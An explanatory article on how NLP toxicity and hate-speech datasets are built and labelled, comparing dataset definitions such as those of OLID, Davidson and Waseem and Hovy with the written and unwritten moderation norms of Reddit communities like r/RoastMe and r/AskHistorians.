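# NLP definitions of toxicity, the norms of online communities, and moderation models trained on datasets

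## What are toxicity datasets, moderation models and community norms?

Toxicity detection is a task in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers collect comments from websites, have people label each one as toxic or harmless, and train a model to predict the labels of new comments. They often propose using these models for content moderation, which means deciding which comments to remove. Online communities already moderate themselves, and their standards only partly overlap with the researchers'.

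"Your teeth are more stained than my toilet" is an insult from r/RoastMe, a community (subreddit) on the discussion site Reddit where people post photographs of themselves so that strangers will mock them. The photograph must show the words "/r/RoastMe" as a sign of consent, and members earn upvotes for wit (Dynel and Poppi, *Quid rides?*, 2019). *Jibes & Delights* (Sodhi, Pant and Mamidi, 2021) includes the same line in a dataset of insults and compliments intended to help tackle online abuse. A model trained on that dataset would very probably flag it.

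Suppose someone in r/AskHistorians, a subreddit for questions about history, asks about food rationing in wartime Britain, and a reader replies that her grandmother told wonderful stories about it. The reply is not rude, and a toxicity model would score it close to zero, but the moderators would remove it. Their rules, which Gilbert (2020) summarises in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, allow only serious, on-topic comments and exclude jokes and anecdotes.

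### From comment to score

A toxicity dataset is usually a collection of comments from social media or an online encyclopedia. Researchers pay or recruit raters to read each comment and label it for toxicity. These raters seldom belong to the community where the comments were posted. Developers then train a classifier on most of the labelled comments and keep the rest to test it. During training, a program feeds a comment to the classifier, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the label. After many corrections, the classifier can score comments that nobody has labelled.

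A dataset can label comments by the community they were posted in, without using raters. Sodhi and colleagues took insults from r/RoastMe and compliments from r/ToastMe and r/FreeCompliments, two subreddits where people exchange praise. They kept only comments with at least three more upvotes than downvotes, because users tend to downvote what is unfunny or off-topic. From these they kept only sentences that mention a physical attribute or a personal trait, which left 68,159 insults and 51,102 compliments. A joke therefore needed the approval of r/RoastMe users to be included as an insult in a dataset meant to counter abuse.

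A trained classifier gives a comment a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the comment is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more severe, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score high. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and for years the default measure in research. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

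Someone must then choose the score above which a comment counts as toxic, and researchers choose different thresholds. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023), a study of misinformation and toxicity on Reddit, uses 0.80 with Perspective's severe-toxicity classifier. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) applies six Perspective classifiers, including the one for severe toxicity, to 10,845 Reddit comments and uses 0.5. A comment with a severe-toxicity score of 0.6 would therefore count as toxic only in the second study.

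Toxicity scores also depend on the choice of model. In *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, Shankaran and Sharma (2024) ran 103,967 Reddit comments through Perspective and a classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset. The two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One crude pun on a singer's name scored 0.02 on Perspective and 0.98 on the other model.

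Flagging a comment is separate from deciding what to do with it. The software can remove the comment at once or queue it for a human moderator. Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill (2019), in *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse*, ask researchers to state which of these uses they have in mind. The distinction matters because a moderator can dismiss a wrong flag in a few seconds, whereas automatic removal deletes the member's comment. Jurgens and colleagues warn that needless removals erode a community's trust in the tools.

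### Counting the errors

Suppose raters label 20 of 100 comments as toxic. A model flags 25 of the 100, including 15 that the raters labeled toxic. The other 10 flagged comments are *false positives*, because the raters considered them harmless. The model also missed 5 toxic comments.

*Precision* is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of toxic comments that the model flagged, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Raising the threshold reduces the number of flags, which usually raises precision and lowers recall. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.67 here. It is low whenever either of them is low. Accuracy is the share of all 100 comments that the model classified correctly, here 85%, which is only five points above what a model would reach by never flagging anything.

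All of these numbers depend on an answer key. Suppose the 100 comments came from r/RoastMe, and that the subreddit's moderators removed only 4 of them, 2 of which the model had flagged. The flags are the same 25 as before:

| | Answer key: raters' labels | Answer key: moderators' removals |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the standard | 20 | 4 |
| Comments the model flags | 25 | 25 |
| Flags that are correct | 15 | 2 |
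| Precision | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The figures are invented, but the effect is general. A published F1 score measures how well a model reproduces one set of labels, so it applies to a community only to the extent that its members would have given the same labels. Jurgens and colleagues do not think precision and recall are enough, even when the labels match the community's judgments. They would also measure how much effort a tool saves moderators, how quickly it lets them respond, and whether they trust it.

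### What the labels measure

Toxicity is a *construct*, an abstract property that researchers cannot observe directly. In most datasets, it means roughly rudeness or disrespect that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. To measure it, researchers must decide which comments to sample, whom to recruit as raters, what instructions to give them, and how to combine their answers when they disagree. These choices are the *operationalisation* of the construct. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the resulting labels measure what they are meant to measure.

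The best classifier in *Jibes & Delights* reproduced the dataset's labels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.972, but it is doubtful whether those labels capture targeted online abuse, the construct of interest. The paper operationalised abuse as upvoted r/RoastMe comments about somebody's looks or character, which the people in the photographs had asked for. The only alternative to an insult was a compliment, so the classifier never had to separate cruel insults from playful ones, as a moderator would need to. Sodhi and colleagues describe the posting as voluntary and note that slurs are rare on r/RoastMe, yet they still hope the work will help to build moderation systems.

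### Who moderates

X, YouTube and Meta's platforms each apply a single policy to everyone and enforce it with human moderators and detection algorithms. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), who present *PluRule*, a benchmark of rule violations from 1,989 subreddits, observe that such systems focus on a few categories, such as hate speech and harassment, and assume that these mean the same thing everywhere. In their view, this favours mainstream norms and leads to more removals for marginalised groups.

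Reddit's paid administrators enforce its site-wide *Content Policy*, which includes bans on harassment, threats of violence and the promotion of hate based on identity. In each subreddit, members who volunteer as moderators write and enforce additional rules. Ordinary users vote on comments, which pushes some up the page and others out of sight.

Volunteer moderators are few relative to subscribers. By Gilbert's count, r/AskHistorians had 35 moderators and 593,788 subscribers in April 2017, or one moderator for about 17,000 people. Software therefore does much of the work. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They found that moderators rely heavily on AutoModerator, a program that moderators configure for their own subreddit. Reddit reports that AutoModerator and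 other automated systems handled 68.6% of removals by moderators in the second half of 2025.

AutoModerator checks comments for words, phrases or patterns that moderators have listed. Unlike a toxicity model, it needs no training data and gives no score; a comment either matches or does not. The method is crude. Discord, a chat platform with a similar filter, gives the example of a pattern that matches any word containing "press", including "espresso". But moderators who dislike the result can edit the list, which they cannot do with the numbers inside a classifier.

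In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, a tool that uses large language models to judge whether a comment violates the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators still write the rules and decide whether to queue suspected violations for review or remove them automatically (Android Authority, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, 2026). Together with two other tools, Rules Hub is meant to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement functions (The Next Web, *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent*, 2026). A model that receives a community's written rules along with the comment is a *rule-conditioned model*. A toxicity classifier receives only the comment, so it applies the standard it learned from its labels to every community.

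### Written rules and unwritten norms

A *community norm* is whatever a community's members and moderators treat as acceptable, written or not. A *community rule* is a norm that they have written down and that moderators can cite. Gilbert notes that on Reddit, breaking a rule leads to removal or a ban, while breaking an unwritten norm brings downvotes from other users.

r/AskHistorians has both. It began in 2011 with few rules, and its moderators wrote more of them after a surge of new subscribers in March 2012, when they could no longer count on newcomers to maintain the standard of the answers. One rule requires people to provide sources if someone asks. Many contributors provide them unasked, a habit that no rule demands and that a newcomer would learn only by reading other people's answers.

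r/RoastMe also has more rules than it appears to. They require that the people in the photographs be adults and forbid "hating" and "bullying". Another rule, headed "don't be evil", forbids posts that imply a wish for physical harm, as Inverse reports in *The strange psychology of Reddit's r/RoastMe*. The other norms are unwritten. Kasunic and Kaufman (2018), in *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, interviewed sixteen participants and found that those who write the insults rely heavily on imagining how the target will take them. Some worry still remained that people might get hurt.

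People evidently learn such norms and switch between them. *The Strange Case of Jekyll and Hyde* (Jung, Asati and colleagues, 2024) identified 17,337 users who took part in both r/RoastMe and its opposite, r/ToastMe. Their language in each subreddit resembled that of its ordinary members, so a user's insults in r/RoastMe are poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Unwritten norms are particularly hard to automate because a developer has no written rule to give a language model. The norms show only in what people post and vote for, and in what moderators remove.

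### Mismatches of scope and of verdict

A toxicity model can fail a community in two ways. In a *scope mismatch*, the community enforces rules that the model's standard does not cover, so even a flawless model would not help with them. The grandmother's stories about rationing are an example. Gilbert's summary of the r/AskHistorians rules has six items, and only one of them, "Be Nice", concerns behaviour that a toxicity model is built to detect. The others deal with such things as the depth of an answer and how recent an event a question may concern. Kachwala and colleagues note that most subreddits treat self-promotion as spam, but communities where artists show their work require it.

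In a *verdict mismatch*, a model and a community both address the same kind of behaviour but judge a given comment differently. The rules of r/RoastMe show that the community cares about cruelty, but it draws the line in a different place than the model. Less extreme cases are probably more common. In interviews for *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), a study of a tool for moderators, six Reddit moderators said that community-specific language complicates toxicity detection. One, from a gaming subreddit, said that phrases a model would label toxic can be praise among players. Another, from a sports subreddit, attributed misclassified comments to emotional talk about matches.

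Models can also miss comments that a community prohibits. Sodhi and colleagues warn that r/RoastMe's inventive insults, which often contain no profanity, may slip past existing filters. In a subreddit that requires civility, such as the debating forum r/ChangeMyView, those insults would break the rules. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for panels of moderators, includes a comment expressing surprise that an opponent managed to create a Reddit account. The moderators removed it as an insult to the person's intelligence, just as they removed a comment that began "you are an idiot".

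If a researcher and a moderator only use different words for the same violation, that is neither kind of mismatch. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) describes a comment in r/classicwow, a gaming subreddit, that called another user a "stupid idiot". A researcher might label it harassment. The subreddit had no separate rule on harassment, so the moderator removed the comment under the civility rule.

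When a toxicity model is evaluated against moderators' decisions, a scope mismatch lowers recall because the model misses whole categories of violation. A verdict mismatch can also lower recall, but in a community like r/RoastMe, where users invite insults, it mainly produces false positives. Better toxicity labels might fix a verdict mismatch, but they won't help the model detect violations of rules unrelated to toxicity, such as a ban on anecdotes.

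Some removed comments are both toxic and against a community's own rules. In one r/AskHistorians thread about wartime photographs of a sex show, Gilbert found that moderators had removed jokes demeaning the women in the pictures. A toxicity model might well have flagged some of those jokes, matching the moderators' decisions without covering the subreddit's rule against jokes. Agreement on comments like these is therefore weak evidence that a model fits the community.

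## How does a definition of toxicity or hate speech become a label?

Turning a definition of toxicity or hate speech into labels requires a series of choices, and any of them can make the labels differ from what a particular community would decide. Four datasets from the 2010s show how this happens.

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) whether comments from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages contained personal attacks. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, the company also released about 160,000 Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity, and then Civil Comments, a much larger set from a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built a dataset of tweets to separate hate speech from language that is merely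 offensive. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues also used tweets for the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which they presented in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019).

| Dataset | Comments | How researchers selected them | Raters per comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | 115,737 | Random sample, plus comments by blocked users | At least 10 | 11.7% attacks |
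| Civil Comments | About 1.8 million | Archive of comments on news sites | Usually 3 to 10 | 8% toxic |
| Davidson | 24,802 | Tweets containing a word from a hate speech lexicon | 3 or more | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive |
| OLID | 14,100 | Tweets matching chosen keywords | 2 or 3 | 33% offensive |

Researchers still evaluate models on OLID, as in *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025). The tweets in OLID and the comments in the other three datasets are more than seven years old, as are the raters' judgments of them.

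### The definition

Later papers tend to repeat Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines toxic language as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives an almost identical definition for Civil Comments.

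The definition requires raters to judge whether a comment is rude and to predict whether it would make people leave. Raters cannot see whether anyone left, so they have to guess how a reader would react, and the definition does not specify which reader. An insult that members of r/RoastMe enjoy might drive a stranger away. A historian might leave a forum because it is full of jokes, even if no rater would call any of them rude. People also disagree about what is rude. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, point out that raters disagree even about a phrase as simple as "I don't like you".

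Wulczyn and colleagues started closer to a community's own standard, because Wikipedia has a policy against personal attacks. But they tested several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. This makes the labels more consistent, though it does not show that the raters understood "personal attack" as Wikipedia's administrators do.

Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They kept the definition strict so that it would not count every teenager who uses homophobic slurs while playing video games, or everyone who quotes rap lyrics, as a hate speaker. OLID's "offensive" category is much broader, since it includes any tweet that contains profanity. One example from Zampieri and colleagues is a tweet celebrating the end of a terrible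 experience, which counts as offensive because it contains a swear word. Of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets, 551 are like this, with swearing aimed at nobody, and many communities would see nothing wrong with them.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, do not propose a definition of hate speech. Drawing on law and social science, they set out five decisions for anyone who writes one:

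1. Which groups count as targets?
2. Do dominant groups count, meaning those that a society's institutions generally favour?
3. Does it matter who is speaking? A definition might exempt people who reclaim a slur against their own group, or be stricter with the powerful.
4. How must the text refer to the group? Khurana and colleagues require a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock you up!" is a threat, but it becomes hate speech only if something connects it to the target's group.
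5. Which potential consequences count? Most definitions include incitement to hatred or violence. Some add discrimination or insult.

Suppose that a member of a forum for women motorcyclists posts a photograph of her own bike in a ditch, and another woman replies, "Women drivers! Ban the lot of them." Here are two definitions that someone could write with the five criteria, and the label that each gives the reply:

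| Criterion | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Gender, race, religion and similar | The same |
| Dominant groups | Count as targets | Do not count |
| Speaker | Irrelevant | Exempt when joking about her own group |
| Reference to the group | Stereotype, characteristic or slur | The same |
| Consequence | Insult, discrimination, hatred or violence | Hatred or violence only |
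| **Label for the reply** | **Hate speech** | **Not hate speech** |

The reply names women and insults them with a stereotype, which is enough for the broad definition. It falls outside the narrow one both because the speaker is a woman joking about women and because a call to ban them from driving is at most a call for discrimination. Both definitions are reasonable for some purpose. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a platform may want broad coverage to keep its users safe, whereas a model that supports law enforcement should pick out only what is clearly punishable. The forum's moderators would presumably prefer the narrow definition, but a rater who saw only the text could not apply its exemption for speakers who belong to the targeted group. The rater could still exclude this reply because it calls for discrimination at most, but if the joke were more violent, the label would depend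 entirely on who wrote it.

Khurana and colleagues also checked which of these decisions are specified in the definitions for 20 English datasets. None of the 20 takes the speaker into account. Only four, including Waseem and Hovy's dataset of racist and sexist tweets, restrict the targets to non-dominant groups. Davidson's is one of two that list no target groups, so the raters had to decide which groups count. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech but sexist ones as merely offensive.

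### Choosing the comments

Abuse is rare on most sites, so a random sample contains few examples for a classifier to learn from. When Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 Wikipedia comments at random, raters considered only 0.9% of them attacks. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. Raters considered 16.9% of these comments attacks. More than 97% of the attacks in the combined dataset come from blocked users.

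Wikipedia's moderation thus influenced the dataset only by affecting whose comments were included, while raters supplied the labels. If administrators tend to overlook some kind of attack, perhaps because it is subtle or because the attacker is a valued editor, the dataset will have few examples of it.

Enriching a sample in this way also inflates a model's precision. A hypothetical model that catches 75% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments would have a precision of 0.83 on the combined dataset, where 11.7% of comments are attacks. On the random sample, which is closer to what a moderator would face, its precision would be 0.25, so three out of four flags would be wrong.

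Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, a lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They downloaded 85.4 million tweets from the 33,458 users they found, and sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed word. The lexicon, which includes "bird" and "charlie", was a poor guide to hate, and a majority of raters saw hate speech in only 5% of the sampled tweets. It also influenced the labels. The sample excluded hateful tweets without a listed word, and Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier tended to miss hate speech that lacked the usual slurs. The sample could easily include tweets by people who use such words casually among friends, and these supplied many of the examples from which the model learned what "offensive" means.

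Zampieri and colleagues wanted about 30% of the tweets in their dataset, OLID, to be offensive. After a trial, they dropped searches that found too few offensive tweets, such as "they are" and replies to the *New Yorker*. They then drew half of the tweets from political searches, including "MAGA", "antifa", "liberals" and "conservatives", because political tweets tend to contain more insults. In the finished dataset, 38% of the tweets found with "liberals" were offensive, compared with 23% for "conservatives". A model trained on OLID learns largely from American political arguments, so it may be of limited help to moderators of forums on unrelated topics, such as knitting.

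A dataset reflects the source of its comments even when keywords weren't used to select them. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes Civil Comments as a collection of comments from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all its comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that raters tagged as mentioning homosexuality. They warn that classifiers often learn the simplest association that predicts the labels. If a model associates the word "gay" with toxicity, it will produce false positives in any community where gay people talk about their lives.

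### What the raters see

Raters usually see little more than the text. Before the tweets in OLID were rated, Zampieri and colleagues discarded all data about the people who wrote them and replaced the names of mentioned users with a placeholder. This protects privacy but makes it harder to tell whether a tweet was addressed to a friend or an opponent. Davidson and colleagues warned raters that no word, however offensive, automatically makes a tweet hateful. They told raters to consider the context in which a word appeared, but the raters had only a single tweet from which to judge it.

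The classifiers get equally little information. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately gave theirs only the text of the comment, without the surrounding discussion or the commenter's past behaviour, partly so that the model could be applied outside Wikipedia.

Context can change the labels raters choose. In a study summarised by Jigsaw, some raters could see the previous comment. This raised the perceived toxicity of some comments and lowered that of others, and a significant number of labels flipped. Surprisingly, giving classifiers the same context did not improve them. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged more comments toxic with context than without it. Raters without context may therefore be too lenient as well as too harsh, since they may not notice that an innocent-looking remark is a jibe. Seeing the previous comment is only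 a modest improvement, because it does not tell a rater what the community's rules are, or whether two people who insult each other are friends.

Berezin and colleagues think that adding context is not enough. The same slur can be an attack, a term of solidarity within a group, or a quotation in someone's appeal against a moderator's decision. They think toxicity arises when a particular audience perceives a violation of its norms and suffers stress as a result, so researchers should measure those two things rather than look for toxicity in the text itself. This is a position paper rather than an experiment, and measuring stress across millions of comments looks impractical. Moderators may also care about more than stress, since r/AskHistorians removes plenty of comments that upset nobody. But Berezin and colleagues seem right about slurs, and that is enough to cast doubt on labels from people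 who see only the text.

### Asking for rules or for opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. *Prescriptive* instructions set a standard that raters must apply whatever they think of it. *Descriptive* instructions ask raters for their own view. Disagreement under prescriptive instructions means that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may show that raters have different beliefs, which the researcher wanted to learn about.

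To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition, which classed a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

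| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control: short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. If *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ). The figures for the descriptive group imply a chance agreement of about 67%, which happens when most votes go to the same label. The observed agreement of 73.9% is therefore only about 7 percentage points higher than chance.

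Raters in the control group were given a definition and asked to be objective, but they agreed no more than raters who were giving their opinions. Raters given only a sentence or two of definition apparently fall back on their own views. Davidson's raters had little more than that, a definition and an explanatory paragraph, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that the dataset does not clearly follow either approach. They consider OLID moderately prescriptive, although its guidelines are very brief.

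Some of the gap is due to the choice of tweets. To encourage disagreement, Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which Davidson's original raters had split, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample. High agreement shows only that raters applied the same rules, not that the rules suit anyone in particular. Crowd workers given guidelines for r/RoastMe might agree just as often on very different labels.

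Prescriptive instructions seem to suit moderation because moderators enforce a standard. Röttger and colleagues recommend them to companies that need a model to apply their content policy, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives similar advice. But detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators used, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021. Few volunteer moderators would write that much, and their community's unwritten norms would still be missing.

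A descriptive survey of members could capture some of those norms. But Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing the range of beliefs in a population takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per comment. Most datasets have three to ten raters per comment.

### From votes to a label

Researchers usually screen raters before relying on them. Wulczyn and colleagues tested raters on ten comments the team had already labelled, and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% right. For OLID, the test questions came from a trial in which six experts labelled tweets. Screening catches people who click at random, but it can also exclude an attentive rater who reads a comment differently from the research team. On borderline banter, that rater may be the one who knows how the community talks. This risk was small for Wulczyn and colleagues because their test excluded only about 2% of raters.

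Researchers then combine the raters' votes into one label. Davidson and colleagues used the majority label and left out tweets without one. In their data, 5% of tweets were labelled hate speech by majority vote but only 1.3% unanimously, so at least one rater disagreed on roughly three quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech, which the final label doesn't record. For OLID, two raters labelled each tweet, and a third was added when they differed on any part of the label, which happened about 40% of the time.

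Wulczyn and colleagues tried keeping the raters' disagreement in the training data. If seven of ten raters saw an attack in a comment, they trained one model on the label "attack" and another on the share of raters, 0.7. They then measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Models trained on the shares did better, even though the majority vote decided which comments counted as attacks in this test. For their best type of model, the figure rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a split vote contains information that is lost in a majority label.

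Civil Comments records the share of raters who found a comment toxic. If seven out of ten did, a model trained on the data might predict a 70% likelihood that a person will find the comment toxic, as VentureBeat explained in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. But the prediction is about people like the raters. A score of 0.9 for an insult in r/RoastMe means that about nine in ten raters would probably call it toxic, even if every member of the subreddit enjoys it.

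To get a yes-or-no label, someone has to pick a cut-off for the share of raters who called a comment toxic. A common choice is 0.5, which nreimers uses in *Toxic Conversation*, a version of Civil Comments on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A comment that splits ten raters evenly is then labeled toxic, but it would be labeled non-toxic if the rule required a strict majority. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a version of the Wikipedia toxicity comments that contains only the majority's label, so people who use that version can't choose another cut-off.

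Where a dataset keeps the share of raters who called each comment toxic, a community could choose its own cut-off. A support group might act on a comment if at least 30% of raters called it toxic, and a gaming forum only if at least 90% did. This helps only if the community ranks comments in the same order as the raters and is just stricter or more lenient. Suppose members of a gaming forum are amused by a crude boast that 90% of raters call toxic, but can't stand a polite sneer at beginners that only 30% call toxic. Any cut-off low enough to catch the sneer will also catch the boast.

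### The finished task and its users

Once the labels exist, other researchers can regroup them for a new task. *HateCheck* (2020), which presents a set of tests for hate speech models, merged Davidson's "offensive" and "neither" categories because it needed a model that gives a yes-or-no answer. Of the 24,783 tweets in the version of the dataset it used, 1,430 became "hateful" and 23,353 "non-hateful", including 19,190 that raters had found offensive. This grouping is sensible for studying hate speech, but a model that learned it perfectly would let all 19,190 offensive tweets through, which the moderators of a forum that requires civility would not want.

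OLID allows more choice because it has labels at three levels. Raters decided whether a tweet was offensive, whether the offence had a target, and whether that target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. A community that tolerates swearing could ignore untargeted profanity and look only at insults and threats. But it could not use OLID to isolate hate speech, because the "group" label covers groups defined by political affiliation as well as by ethnicity, religion or gender.

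Each level of OLID's labels became a contest at SemEval, a series of competitions in which teams build models for the same task. About 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results, as Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues report in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019). In a follow-up contest, *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), teams built models for the first level, classifying texts as offensive or not, in several languages. By then hundreds of people had worked on reproducing OLID's labels, and contestants aimed for a high F1 score, whether or not any moderator needed those labels.

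Researchers could guard against this by saying who should use a model and for what. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) examined how often researchers do so. They read the abstracts and introductions of 49 highly cited papers on hate speech and related topics, noting each paper's methods, goals and who was supposed to act on the results. They then classified how each paper framed its purpose, allowing more than one framing per paper.

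About 64% of the framings were vague. The most common, at 45%, was "vague identification", in which researchers present a system for detecting toxic content without saying who will act on its output or how. Only around 15% clearly specified a practical use against hate speech. These figures fit a total of 76 framings, so they are probably not percentages of the 49 papers. One vague framing comes from a 2019 paper led by Ousidhoum, who is also an author of the study. Its introduction says that current filters are insufficient and that better detection is needed, but not who would use the model.

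The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Chamoun and colleagues counted only explicit statements, so they would class a paper as vague if it first mentioned moderators in its conclusion. Agreement between the two annotators was also moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. Still, an intended user mentioned only in the conclusion probably had little influence on how the researchers built the dataset. Without a user in mind, researchers have no good basis for choosing between a broad and a narrow definition, or for deciding whether a tweet with a cheerful swear word should get the same label as an insult.

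## How is sexism defined and labelled?

Sexism is a narrower idea than toxicity, but researchers still disagree on what it covers. A compliment, a joke, a slight against men or a woman's account of being groped on the subway may count as sexist in one dataset but not in another.

### Tweets about a cooking show

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, built a dataset of racist and sexist tweets that other researchers later extended and relabelled. They collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them. A tweet counted as offensive if it met any of eleven criteria. These included using a sexist or racial slur, and attacking, silencing or negatively stereotyping a minority. A tweet also counted if it criticised a minority without a well-founded argument or with a straw man, or misrepresented the truth about one. Other criteria were promoting hate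 speech or violent crime, defending xenophobia or sexism, and supporting a "problematic" hashtag. An ambiguous tweet on any of these topics counted if the user's screen name was offensive.

Waseem and Hovy based their criteria on an essay on white privilege and on common sense. Most of the criteria concern "a minority", which fits racism better than sexism. Only those on slurs and on defending xenophobia or sexism mention sexism.

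Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms included "feminazi", "notallmen", "gamergate" and "MKR". The last is the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants often attracted sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy acknowledge that many of the tweets they labelled sexist came from viewers of the show.

They found 3,383 sexist tweets by 613 users, an average of about 5.5 each, but do not report how many the most prolific of these users wrote. Only nine users wrote the 1,972 racist tweets, which make up 37% of all the tweets labelled as hateful, so a model could do well at detecting racism just by recognising how those nine people write.

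Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves and then asked a gender studies student, a woman, to review the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism, and 98% of the reviewer's changes were to "neither sexist nor racist". Waseem and Hovy had labelled the tweet "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" sexist, as they did many tweets that lacked context, but the reviewer saw no sexism in it. Moderators of a forum for fans of the show would probably have read it as a comment on the tarts.

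### What people say and how they say it

*Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen et al., 2020) takes its definition of sexism from psychology. It derives four kinds of sexist content from 764 statements, such as "Men are better leaders than women," in questionnaires that measure attitudes to women, men and gender roles. The four kinds are expectations about how women or men should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsements of inequality, and denials that inequality exists or rejections of feminism. The questionnaires cover both *hostile sexism*, which is openly antagonistic, and *benevolent sexism*, which praises women while treating them as weak or in need of protection.

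People can also be sexist without stating an opinion, for instance by calling someone a "basic bitch". Samory and colleagues therefore had raters judge content and phrasing separately, and counted a message as sexist if either was sexist. "Women are inferior to men" has sexist content in civil language. "Are you fucking stupid?" is uncivil but not sexist.

Five crowd workers applied this scheme to each tweet in samples from three sources: Waseem and Hovy's data, the benevolently sexist tweets that Jha and Mamidi had added to it, and tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". The researchers removed that phrase before rating because it made raters expect sexism.

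| Source of the tweets | Tweets rated | Judged sexist by at least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, "sexist" | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Waseem and Hovy, "neither" | 678 | 8 (1%) |
| Jha and Mamidi, benevolent sexism | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| "Call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |

Samory and colleagues conclude that most of the tweets in the older sexist sets were mislabelled, which is true by their definition of sexism. Waseem and Hovy used a different definition, which covers things like support for a hashtag. But they probably did label too many tweets as sexist, because most of the changes their own reviewer made were from sexist to neither.

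Samory and colleagues then tested whether classifiers had learned to recognise sexism or only the words that tend to accompany it. They paid crowd workers to change sexist messages as little as possible so that they still made sense but were no longer sexist. For example, replacing "smart" with "tall" makes "women are usually not as smart as men" harmless. The harder version of the test used these edits in place of all the ordinary non-sexist messages. A simple word-based classifier trained on the older tweets had an F1 of around 90% on the ordinary test and below 70% on the harder one. Such a classifier would be of little use in a forum where people often discuss differences between men and women.

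Adding edited messages to the training data made the classifiers more robust. Even so, the best model scored only 63% on the questionnaire statements, which express sexist views in neutral language.

The labels used to train a classifier can reverse what a word indicates. In Waseem and Hovy's classifier, "kat", the name of a woman on *My Kitchen Rules*, was among the strongest signs that a tweet was sexist. In the classifier that Samory and colleagues trained on the new labels, it was a sign that a tweet was *not* sexist, because raters had judged many attacks on her to be merely rude.

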